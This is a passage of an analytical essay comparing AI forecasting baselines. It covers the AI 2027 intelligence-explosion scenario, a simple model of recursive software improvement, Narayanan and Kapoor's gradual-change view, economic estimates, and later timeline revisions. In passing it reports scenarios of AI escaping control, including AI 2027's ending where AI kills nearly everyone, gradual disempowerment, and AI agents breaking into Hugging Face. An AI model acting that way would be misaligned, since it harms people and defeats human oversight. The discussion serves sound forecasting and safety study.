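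Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) stopped in 2026, before the intelligence explosion, and the sequel he had promised did not appear while he worked at OpenAI. According to Astral Codex Ten, he founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, to write it after he left the company in 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) continues through the explosion to 2030 and beyond.

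"AI 2027" gets past Vinge's wall partly by concentrating on physical limits that even a superior mind would face. In one branch of the story, a company in 2028 has AI systems that design robots at superhuman speed, but it still needs factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so "AI 2027" supposes that converting a tenth of the car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. A reader can dispute that figure without knowing what a superintelligence would think. Much of the story also follows company staff, officials and voters, whose behaviour is easier to guess.

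In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the team forced itself to give the AIs specific goals, although he put the chance of those particular goals at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The authors admit that they set themselves "an impossible task", which they compare to predicting the course of a third world war that starts in 2027, but they point out that the US military still finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. Kahn had made the same case for war scenarios at RAND. Vinge's wall is therefore better understood as a rapid loss of confidence, which makes a story less reliable but still possible to write.

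### A minimal model of the feedback

Whether Good's process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it does on a fixed set of chips, and let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Then:

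S ∝ E^r, and therefore E ∝ S^(1/r)

The length of each doubling follows in four steps:

1. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r).
2. Since E grows by this factor at every doubling, the additional effort that a doubling requires is also 2^(1/r) times what the previous one required.
3. Once AI does all the research, doubling S also doubles the amount of research done each month, because the same chips now do twice as much work.
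4. Time is effort divided by the rate of work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

The table applies the formula to three values of r, with a first doubling of six months in each case.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings (months) | Total for five | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 35% longer | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months | About 27 years |
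| 1 | Same length | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 2 | About 29% shorter | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months | Just under 20 months |

When r is 0.7, the feedback is too weak to cause an explosion. A fixed staff of human researchers would need about 16 months for the second doubling. AI cuts this to about eight months, but each later doubling still takes longer than the one before. When r is exactly 1, the growing workforce just offsets the growing difficulty, and software improves at a steady exponential rate.

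When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that their total length is finite:

6 / (1 − 2^(−1/2)) ≈ 20.5 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, so the model produces an explosion without any sudden invention or change in its rules. The relationship between effort and progress stays the same throughout.

The result is very sensitive to r. At 0.9, each doubling takes about 8 percent longer than the last, while at 1.2 the infinite series of doublings ends after 55 months. Researchers can estimate r from past data. If software quality doubled six times while cumulative effort doubled five times, r was about 1.2. But if they missed one doubling of effort, r was only 1 and there would be no explosion. Both effort and quality are hard to measure, so the historical record may not be enough to determine whether r is above 1.

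### Where the idealisation breaks down

No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it would. He treats the infinity as a sign that some process missing from the model must take over earlier. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in an equation for the growth rate, which equals 2 − 1/r in the notation used here.)

One missing process is the exhaustion of possible improvements. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, has been halving every year. If AI suddenly made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. Research would reach this limit in weeks instead of the years that human researchers would have needed.

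Ord adds the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In the model, software improves continuously, and every small gain speeds up research at once. In practice, developers often have to train and test a new system before they can use it. If this always takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can occur before any given date, so growth can't become infinite however large each gain is. In the r = 2 case, the eighth doubling would take about 16 days, while the training run for the fictional Agent-4 in *AI 2027* takes about three weeks. A single run could still yield several doublings, so progress could remain faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, which Ord regards as the default case.

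The model also leaves out experiments. Better software provides more research labour but no additional chips to test ideas on. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for this. In their scenario, the leading company in March 2027 has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster than a person, but its algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI. They call the figure an uncertain best guess. If the shortage of chips is worse than they suppose, a vast increase in labour could achieve very little.

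In a model that measures software by work per chip, better software means more AI workers, not more intelligent ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. A single clever idea might save a thousand experiments, but nobody has a good way to measure intelligence that would fit into the equations.

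These limits rule out infinite growth but still allow improvement to accelerate at first. At r = 2, five doublings would make the software 32 times better in 17 months, a very large change even if improvement stopped there. A planner therefore needs to know how many doublings are possible before improvement reaches a limit, which r alone does not determine.

### An explosion as an extrapolation

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff derived an intelligence explosion by continuing an ordinary trend and changing who did the work. As Ord recounts, Solomonoff started from Moore's Law and supposed that computing speed doubles every two years. If AI systems took over the research, each doubling would make them think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit into four years. This is the limiting case of a very large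 r, because Solomonoff assumed that each doubling requires no more effort than the last. The real trend has needed ever more labour and capital, so his four years were far too optimistic.

A break can also come from two trends with very different growth rates, even without feedback. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues this about research as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, better algorithms cut the computation needed by about a factor of three each year, and Anthropic informally estimates another factor of three from improvements after the main training. The paper estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human labour.

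An invented example shows why such growth is easy to miss. Human research effort starts at 100 units and grows by 4 percent a year, while AI effort starts at 0.01 units and grows tenfold each year.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 2 | 108 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 112 | 10 | 12% |
| 4 | 117 | 100 | 77% |
| 5 | 122 | 1,000 | 417% |

An observer who tracks only the total sees almost no change for two years, much like someone who watched only the price of oil before 1973.

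The example assumes that AI labour can replace human labour, which is the weakest step in the argument. Until AI systems can do most of a research job, more copies of them may add little. The paper also concedes that progress would be less explosive in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The argument supports a large acceleration if AI can replace human labour, but the trends do not establish that it will.

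Whether extending a trend leads to an explosion therefore depends on which trend the forecaster extends. If performance has improved by a steady amount each year, extending that line gives gradual change. If the forecaster instead extends the relationship between research effort and performance, and counts AI as part of the effort, the same history can imply an explosion. Schon complained in 1967 that forecasters can choose which quantity to plot, and here that choice largely determines whether the explosion counts as a surprise.

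### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024, and the AI Futures Project published the scenario on 3 April 2025. The authors' stated goal was "predictive accuracy". They started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the result and started again several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

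For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* relies heavily on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, it bends the trends upward to allow for AI's contribution to research. This AI-driven speed-up applies only to algorithms, which the scenario credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, so tenfold faster algorithmic progress makes total progress about five times faster.

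| Date in the scenario | Speed-up in algorithmic progress at the leading company |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 |
| August 2027 | 25 |
| September 2027 | 50 |

AI 2027 dates the stages of the explosion by estimating how long each would take if only humans improved the software, then shortening the estimate to account for AI's help. In its race ending, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and the best AI researchers in August. By December, it far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task.

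The March date depends on an extrapolation with a strong theoretical adjustment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete as the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite its finding that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The best systems of March 2025 could complete tasks of roughly one hour about half the time. At the four-month rate, Kokotajlo and colleagues would get six more doublings by March 2027, which would bring the length to 64 hours. Their curve reaches tasks that take years, with 80 percent reliability, because they assume that the doublings become faster.

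In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave two reasons for this. A system that is better than people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an unlimited time horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. He also thought it would take fewer new skills to go from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. These are reasonable grounds for expecting acceleration eventually, but they hardly help to predict when it will happen. Lifland acknowledged that the shape of the curve was hard to set and that he relied mainly on his intuitions about difficulty. The central case follows a trend that speeds up, to which his original model gave 45 percent. The model gave another 45 percent to an ordinary exponential and 10 percent to a slower trend.

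The published forecasts can also mislead readers about the order in which the team worked. Lifland said the team completed much of the computing forecast early and built it into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later, when moving the explosion to 2028 or making it half as fast would have meant a lot of rewriting. These later forecasts informed the order and spacing of some milestones but served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. They therefore support the dates less strongly than they would if the team had made them first and based the story on the results.

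The tabletop exercises helped with the human reactions in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. The game's story begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The organisers start there, before the intelligence explosion, because they consider it the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction.

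### The choice of year and Kahn's reasons

The authors kept the story at 2027 because it was their modal year, and one of them called it roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland's own median for broadly superhuman AI was around 2031 when the scenario appeared. The authors called the pace of improvement within 2027 "roughly our median guess" and thought it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. A year's progress could therefore take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Because their central case combines a most likely date with a median estimate of pace, no single percentile describes it.

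Kahn and Wiener had chosen the continued trend because they thought it the least improbable of many improbable futures. Kokotajlo and colleagues followed nearly the same rule when they chose the year they thought most likely for the explosion, though the timing was uncertain. Their baselines are opposite mainly because the two groups held different beliefs about technology. Kahn and Wiener had also called their choice almost arbitrary, whereas the AI Futures team thought 2027 stood out at least a little and offered arguments and calculations for it.

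Both groups also wanted a baseline that others could argue with. The AI Futures team offered $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and hoped that specific predictions would later show who had been right. Their baseline is close to the "norm for comparison and disagreement" that Kahn and Wiener had in mind, but the AI Futures team also aimed for accuracy, so they cannot defend it by saying it was never meant as a forecast.

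A vivid story can make a future seem more likely than its authors believe it is. Lifland saw the vividness as an advantage because readers find a scenario more pressing than an abstract argument. He also said the team wrote a second ending partly to avoid seeming too confident about one outcome. In one ending, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes to keep racing, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and people keep control. But the explosion begins in 2027, before the two stories split, so the second ending doesn't address doubts about the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's home page to prevent misunderstandings about the date.

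In July 2026 the same team published another scenario, *AI 2040*, which had a different purpose from the forecast in *AI 2027*. The thirteen years between the titles therefore do not show how far the team's expected date had moved. The team had revised its dates, and its forecasts give those revisions.

### What *AI 2027* leaves out

Kahn and Wiener listed what their projection excluded, but *AI 2027* leaves readers to infer most of its exclusions from the story. The table covers both endings.

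| Matter | Treatment in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Supply grows on trend through 2027, with no severe shortage. Taiwan still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips in August 2027. |
| War | The United States and China attack each other's computers and move forces around Taiwan, but never fight a shooting war. |
| Economy | The stock market rises by 30 percent in 2026 and booms in 2027. There is no recession or collapse in AI investment. |
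| Public reaction | Included. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in 2026, and a leaked memo causes a massive backlash in October 2027. |
| Regulation | Partly included. The government imposes security rules and joins an oversight committee, but no law slows the leading company before the October vote. |

The assumption that the supply of computing power stays on trend is still demanding. By late 2025 in the scenario, the leading company has spent $100 billion on data centres, uses two gigawatts of electricity, and is building enough to at least double its network during 2026. The scenario cautiously keeps computing power growing at its normal pace even after AI begins to transform software research. But even that pace requires lenders, power companies and a factory system centred on Taiwan to keep delivering without a major interruption.

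AI 2027 develops public reaction and government oversight more fully. In July 2027, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of the leading company. Rival firms call for regulation to slow it down, but it already has the president's support. In the slower ending, public pressure helps bring about the committee's vote. The scenario assumes that people will resist the technology, but too late to prevent the explosion from starting.

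Until late 2027, the story is close to surprise-free in everything except AI and its consequences, which include the theft of the model, the protests and the oversight committee. It leaves out most of the disruptions that Kahn and Wiener ruled out for the old nations, such as invasion, depression and natural disaster. This description no longer fits after 2027, because by 2030 a robot economy has displaced humanity in one ending, and in the other there is a world government under American control.

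Leaving out unrelated shocks probably makes a scenario's date too early. A financial crash or an earthquake in Taiwan would usually delay AI, and few such shocks would speed it up. This is one reason a forecaster's median can be later than the date in a scenario where nothing else goes wrong.

Lifland described how writing period by period contributes to the problem. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely development will never include it, even though it has about a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland thought they had probably not gone far enough. They also worried that critics would seize on any one bizarre event. The method tends to produce a surprise-free future even when the writers don't intend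 one, and in this scenario only the trends in AI were strong enough to overcome that tendency.

Leaving a shooting war out of *AI 2027* is harder to justify than leaving out an earthquake, because the intelligence explosion in the story makes war more likely. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan in August 2027, and the White House asks for plans to strike Chinese data centres. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, players sometimes invaded Taiwan, and a few games ended in a third world war. The project therefore knew of this consequence of its central case and left it out of both endings. A chip buyer or defence ministry that uses *AI 2027* for planning would have to add it.

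## Baselines of gradual change for AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, by coincidence. Its central case is a gradual-change baseline, in which AI spreads and improves over decades without runaway feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people can adopt, regulate and control AI much as they did earlier technologies, and they count even electricity and the internet as normal. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

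### A causal chain with four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the time between a laboratory result and its effects on society. A company may invent a method in months, but then someone has to build a product around it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adjust. The examples in the table come from slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

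| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems, and a research community that may be poor at finding new paradigms |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model is not yet a useful and reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI | People change their habits slowly |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and professional rules have to change, often through collective action |

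*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives some evidence for the later stages. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

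Some of these barriers are firmer than others. A software update will not reorganise air traffic control, but one did remove an obstacle that had looked like slow human learning. When OpenAI's next product, GPT-5, chose the model automatically, the use of thinking models rose dramatically.

A hypothetical diagnostic system illustrates the causal argument. It needs two years of research, one year to become a product, three years before doctors use it well, and six years before hospitals, insurers and regulators have adjusted. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 10.2. Patients would hardly notice the difference, although someone extrapolating AI capabilities would expect a revolution.

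Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to treat the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as support for their view. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. A forecaster who only extended a trend would have to revise the forecast after either one.

The argument is weakest where a new capability needs little diffusion. An AI company can use a model for its own research the day training ends, without having to persuade customers or change any law. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress depends on feedback between research and everyday use with *AI 2027*, where a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If a laboratory can do without that feedback, several of their speed limits do not apply until its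 AI systems are used outside the laboratory.

### A default without a Standard World

Narayanan and Kapoor offer almost none of the detail about cities, incomes and borders that Kahn and Wiener put in their baseline. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They think technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, and they cite as an example Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about society.

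Narayanan and Kapoor recommend their framework as a "historically grounded default" for comparing more exceptional accounts. This is close to Kahn and Wiener's "norm for comparison and disagreement", but it gives critics less to disagree with because it contains few dates or quantities. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe it as partly a prescription, since they believe that political choices could still lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If AI's effects turned out to be abrupt, they could therefore attribute this either to a flaw in their theory or to political choices. They have made some predictions that could be proved wrong, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

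Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the thesis more than they have revised it. Their *At a glance* lists essays up to August 2026 that apply it to legal services, software engineering and other fields, and the original essay is still first on the list.

Some readers object to the name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a gradual path may still end in systems able to replace people in much of what they do, and that "normal" is then the wrong word. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are only recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The objection to the label is fair, but it doesn't undermine their causal argument. A gradual-change baseline can also end very far from where it began, as the Standard World did.

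### What the economists hold constant

Economists' figures for gradual change differ widely. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably affect in that time, a little under 5 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 percent. In 2023 Goldman Sachs economists expected widespread adoption to raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examined a scenario in which machines take over all human work within twenty years and economic growth rises from about 2 to 18 percent a year.

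An economy of 100 that grows by 2 percent a year reaches about 122 in ten years. Acemoglu's gain would bring it to about 123 if output rose in line with productivity, and Goldman Sachs's would bring it to about 130. At 18 percent a year, it would reach about 523. The two lower estimates describe a change in the level of output over a decade, after which growth could return to its old rate, while Korinek and Suh describe a lasting change in the growth rate.

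Korinek and Suh called one of their scenarios "baseline AGI" to distinguish it from their aggressive scenario, in which full automation takes only five years. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. In their paper, "baseline" means a reference case among several paths to full automation, not a continuation of present trends.

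O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put futures from "modest growth" to "intelligence explosion" on one chart and explain why they differ so much. The high estimates assume AGI and self-improving AI, which most economists do not expect. The low ones assume small gains, limited by slow adoption and saturated demand, and are based only on recent models such as GPT-4. Part of the gap arises because O'Neill and colleagues extend each study's implied growth rate to 2050, but the estimates of Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs covered ten years.

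Assuming that AI will not improve beyond recent models is a much stronger assumption than continuity. Even a naive projection would continue the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. An economist who holds AI's abilities fixed extends every trend except AI progress itself. The result is useful for estimating what existing systems are worth, but it is a poor forecast of AI's effect on the economy in ten years.

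Korinek later worked with another reference case. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, considers modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the resulting levels of output beside a line for an economy without AI. All four lines start from about $31 trillion in January 2026, and the average growth rates in the last column are calculated from these levels.

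| Scenario | Output in January 2030 (trillion dollars) | Difference from no AI | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 33.6 | | 2.0% |
| Modest | 34.1 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 36.3 | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| Extreme | 44.4 | 32.4% | 9.4% |

In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. According to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* (2026), Anthropic thinks this would probably require both self-improving AI and very rapid adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both.

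The line without AI is a baseline for comparison, much like the IPCC's scenarios without new climate policy. Nobody expects it to come true, since companies were already using AI when the paper appeared. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults and found that the median answers matched the substantial scenario. Public expectations are weak evidence about what will happen, so the survey gives little reason to treat that scenario as the central case.

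### Scenario sets without a central case

Most official bodies avoid choosing a single baseline. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats slower, steady and sharply faster progress to 2030 as plausible. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published four trajectories to 2030, from a stall to an acceleration. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. In one of them, "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption. According to Financial Express' *AI and 2030* (2026), another includes an economic boom in which people stay involved in most tasks, and a third combines rapid progress with widespread job losses.

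*Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), written for business leaders at the Wharton School in November, also plots several trajectories. Snyder starts from six months of news that pointed in very different directions, including AI agents' break-in at the software company Hugging Face. Sarma and colleagues likewise endorse no single forecast.

Refusing to choose a baseline is honest when the evidence is poor, but a planner may still need a single figure. Suppose an education ministry has to fund retraining for 2030, and would need 20,000 places if AI progress slowed, 60,000 if it continued and 400,000 if it took off. The simple average, 160,000, suits none of the three futures, and without probabilities the ministry has no reason to use an average. An official in a hurry will probably pick 60,000 because it is the middle figure and "continued" sounds safe. The trend then becomes the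 baseline without anyone having argued for it. The British set makes this easy because it defines all three trajectories in relation to current trends.

Planners can partly make up for having no central case. O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future* recommends looking for actions that make sense in every scenario. For example, the ministry could fund 60,000 places and design the courses so that colleges can expand them quickly. Sarma and colleagues add that planners should revise assumptions that depend on slow progress if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

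This works less well for large, irreversible investments. O'Reilly's *What if AI in 2026 and beyond* contrasts two futures for the companies borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. If AI transforms the economy abruptly, the loans are prudent. If AI is a normal technology, the spending resembles the overbuilding of fibre-optic cable around 1999, and the companies will have to write most of it off. Lenders have to decide before any trigger occurs, and scenarios without probabilities give them little help.

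BCG's *Beyond Tomorrow* treats explosive growth from AI and robots as possible but not the most likely course to 2050, so it concentrates on four futures that stay fairly close to historical norms. Euro.cz's *Co čeká svět v roce 2050*, a Czech report on the study, describes them. In the first, cyberwars push governments into cooperating on safe AI. In the second, the richest 1 percent own half of the world's wealth. In the third, there are rival blocs and a new cold war, and in the fourth, extreme weather leads to an alliance on climate. An economist at the bank ING told Euro.cz that each future merely extends existing trends.

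BCG's four futures closely resemble Kahn and Wiener's eight variations, in which the politics differed but growth always continued. BCG is also inconsistent in excluding explosive growth as improbable, since, according to Euro.cz, it does not present its own four futures as the most probable ones. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", because preparing for harder cases often produces measures that also help in easier ones.

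### Two lists of exclusions

Kahn and Wiener listed what their projection ruled out. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor the economists with low estimates give such a list, but their arguments imply one.

| Possible surprise | *AI as Normal Technology* | Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|
| Much more capable models | Included | Left out |
| AI speeds up AI research | Allowed, but it does not lead to superintelligence | Left out |
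| Organisations drop their safeguards and adopt AI within months | Ruled out in the default case for uses with serious consequences | Ruled out by the assumed pace of adoption |
| People lose control of AI systems | Ruled out, because Narayanan and Kapoor think control does not depend on giving AI the right goals | Left out |
| War, financial crash or revolt against AI | Possible, but not developed | Left out |

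On this reading, the economists' projection excludes nearly every technical development that could happen faster than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude much less. They include rapid technical progress, as Kahn and Wiener included their hundred innovations, but assume that society absorbs it slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends mostly on the third row. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises their evidence that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes endanger people, and that many systems in those fields still use decades-old statistical tools. This is good evidence about peacetime institutions whose managers fear lawsuits. But a government at war, or one that believes a rival is about to pull ahead, might waive the rules their argument depends on. Like Kahn and Wiener, who assumed that governments would keep managing their economies well, Narayanan and Kapoor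 do not describe the world in which their main assumption fails.

### AI's effect on AI research

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies. Electric motors spread slowly and did not design better motors, whereas by 2026 AI was doing part of the work of developing better AI. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February of that year, starts by observing that the leading American laboratories have begun to automate large parts of their research, so people should now argue about how this will happen rather than whether it will. Salvaggio (2026), a sceptic, cites in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* an estimate by METR that AI assistance already accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

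If AI is contributing to research, a baseline that leaves out that contribution is no longer surprise-free. Wack's team at Shell included the oil disruption in its surprise-free scenario for the same reason. By that standard, the low economic estimates need revision. The objection is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for AI that improves AI but argue that it matters less than their critics believe.

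Two arguments support baselines of gradual change, one about bottlenecks within AI research and the other about bottlenecks outside it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are external, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

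The replies would fail under different conditions. Naam's depends on a measured quantity that could change with the next generation of models. Narayanan and Kapoor's could still hold after that change, because hospitals and courts would be as slow as before. Yet they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Such self-improvement would make little difference if all the important limits were external, so their confidence seems to rest partly on the belief, stated elsewhere in the guide, that researchers are nowhere near achieving it.

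A gradual-change baseline can also include AI's help with research without assuming an intelligence explosion. The microscope made science more productive for centuries without causing runaway progress. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then stayed there, a forecaster could steepen the trend line and keep the gradual-change baseline.

The harder problem is deciding when a steeper line is no longer enough. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI has left the pattern of earlier technologies:

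- simple scaling models stop predicting AI's performance;
- AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it;
- computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress;
- labour markets, schools and the law are overwhelmed within months, when they would normally adapt over years.

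These signs of gradual change are useful because people can check them while events are still unfolding, but two of them could give false reassurance. Human oversight is a poor dividing line between gradual and discontinuous change, because research could run many times faster while people still formally approved each step. Regular scaling doesn't prove continuity either, since Solomonoff derived an explosion in AI progress from a regular trend.

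### Conflict over the expectation of AI

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička draws on sociology to criticise two accounts of "gradual disempowerment", one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and politics to AI systems. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In both accounts, feedback only makes matters worse, and nobody organises to reverse the trend.

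Jedlička mainly argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke strikes, bans or a confrontation between states before anyone has built it. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", a discontinuity in society caused by the approach of a technical threshold, whether or not AI ever crosses it.

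Jedlička's criticism was not directed at Narayanan and Kapoor, and it applies to them only in part. They too reject the idea that technology determines its own effects, and they expect social consequences to be unpredictable. But they treat institutions mainly as slowing AI, whereas in Jedlička's account institutions and movements can also cause sudden change. The criticism applies more fully to the low economic estimates, because they leave out politics entirely.

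Borrowing for data centres could cause such a break in the economy even if AI spreads gradually. Investors lend because they expect an abrupt transformation. If AI spreads only as fast as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, the revenue may arrive too late to repay the loans, and a financial crash could follow.

Jedlička does not estimate how likely such conflicts are or when they might begin, and he uses his historical cases mainly to illustrate recurring patterns. It is also unclear whether the conflicts would slow AI's spread or speed it up. A strike or a ban would slow it, perhaps below the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but a government afraid of falling behind a rival might remove the safeguards that keep it gradual.

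## How the two defaults have fared since April 2025

The *AI 2027* team gave dates and quantities so that people could check them, and in February 2026 it checked the first year's predictions itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The team later revised the estimate to closer to 75 percent.

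A shortfall of that size would delay the point at which AI matches the best human coders by only about 8 to 12 months. The scenario puts this in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the same progress would take about 35 months, moving the date to March 2028. At 75 percent, it would take about 31 months, moving the date to November 2027. The calculation is crude, because progress in the scenario speeds up over time and the grade covers only the slower opening.

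*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, was more favourable. It found progress about a month behind the scenario, since essentially everything due in August had happened by the end of September.

The first year was a poor test of the two baselines because the disputed part of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, had hardly begun. For 2025, the scenario mostly extended existing trends, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may advance quickly. Progress was fast but slower than in the scenario, which slightly favours the gradual-change baseline.

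### Dates that moved later, then earlier

On 31 December 2025 the team published a rebuilt forecasting model with longer dates. The model focused on the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. From August the table uses a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

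| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (median) | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The last revision is larger than it looks because the milestone also changed. In April Lifland expected AI to replace human coders around mid-2030. By November he thought it likely that AI would replace human researchers, a harder job, three years before that.

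Other forecasters also shortened their dates in early 2026. A researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave his reasons in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Two new models had beaten his expectations, which meant little by itself because some models will always be above trend, but then the next models also beat his expectations. He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, when success was easy to check.

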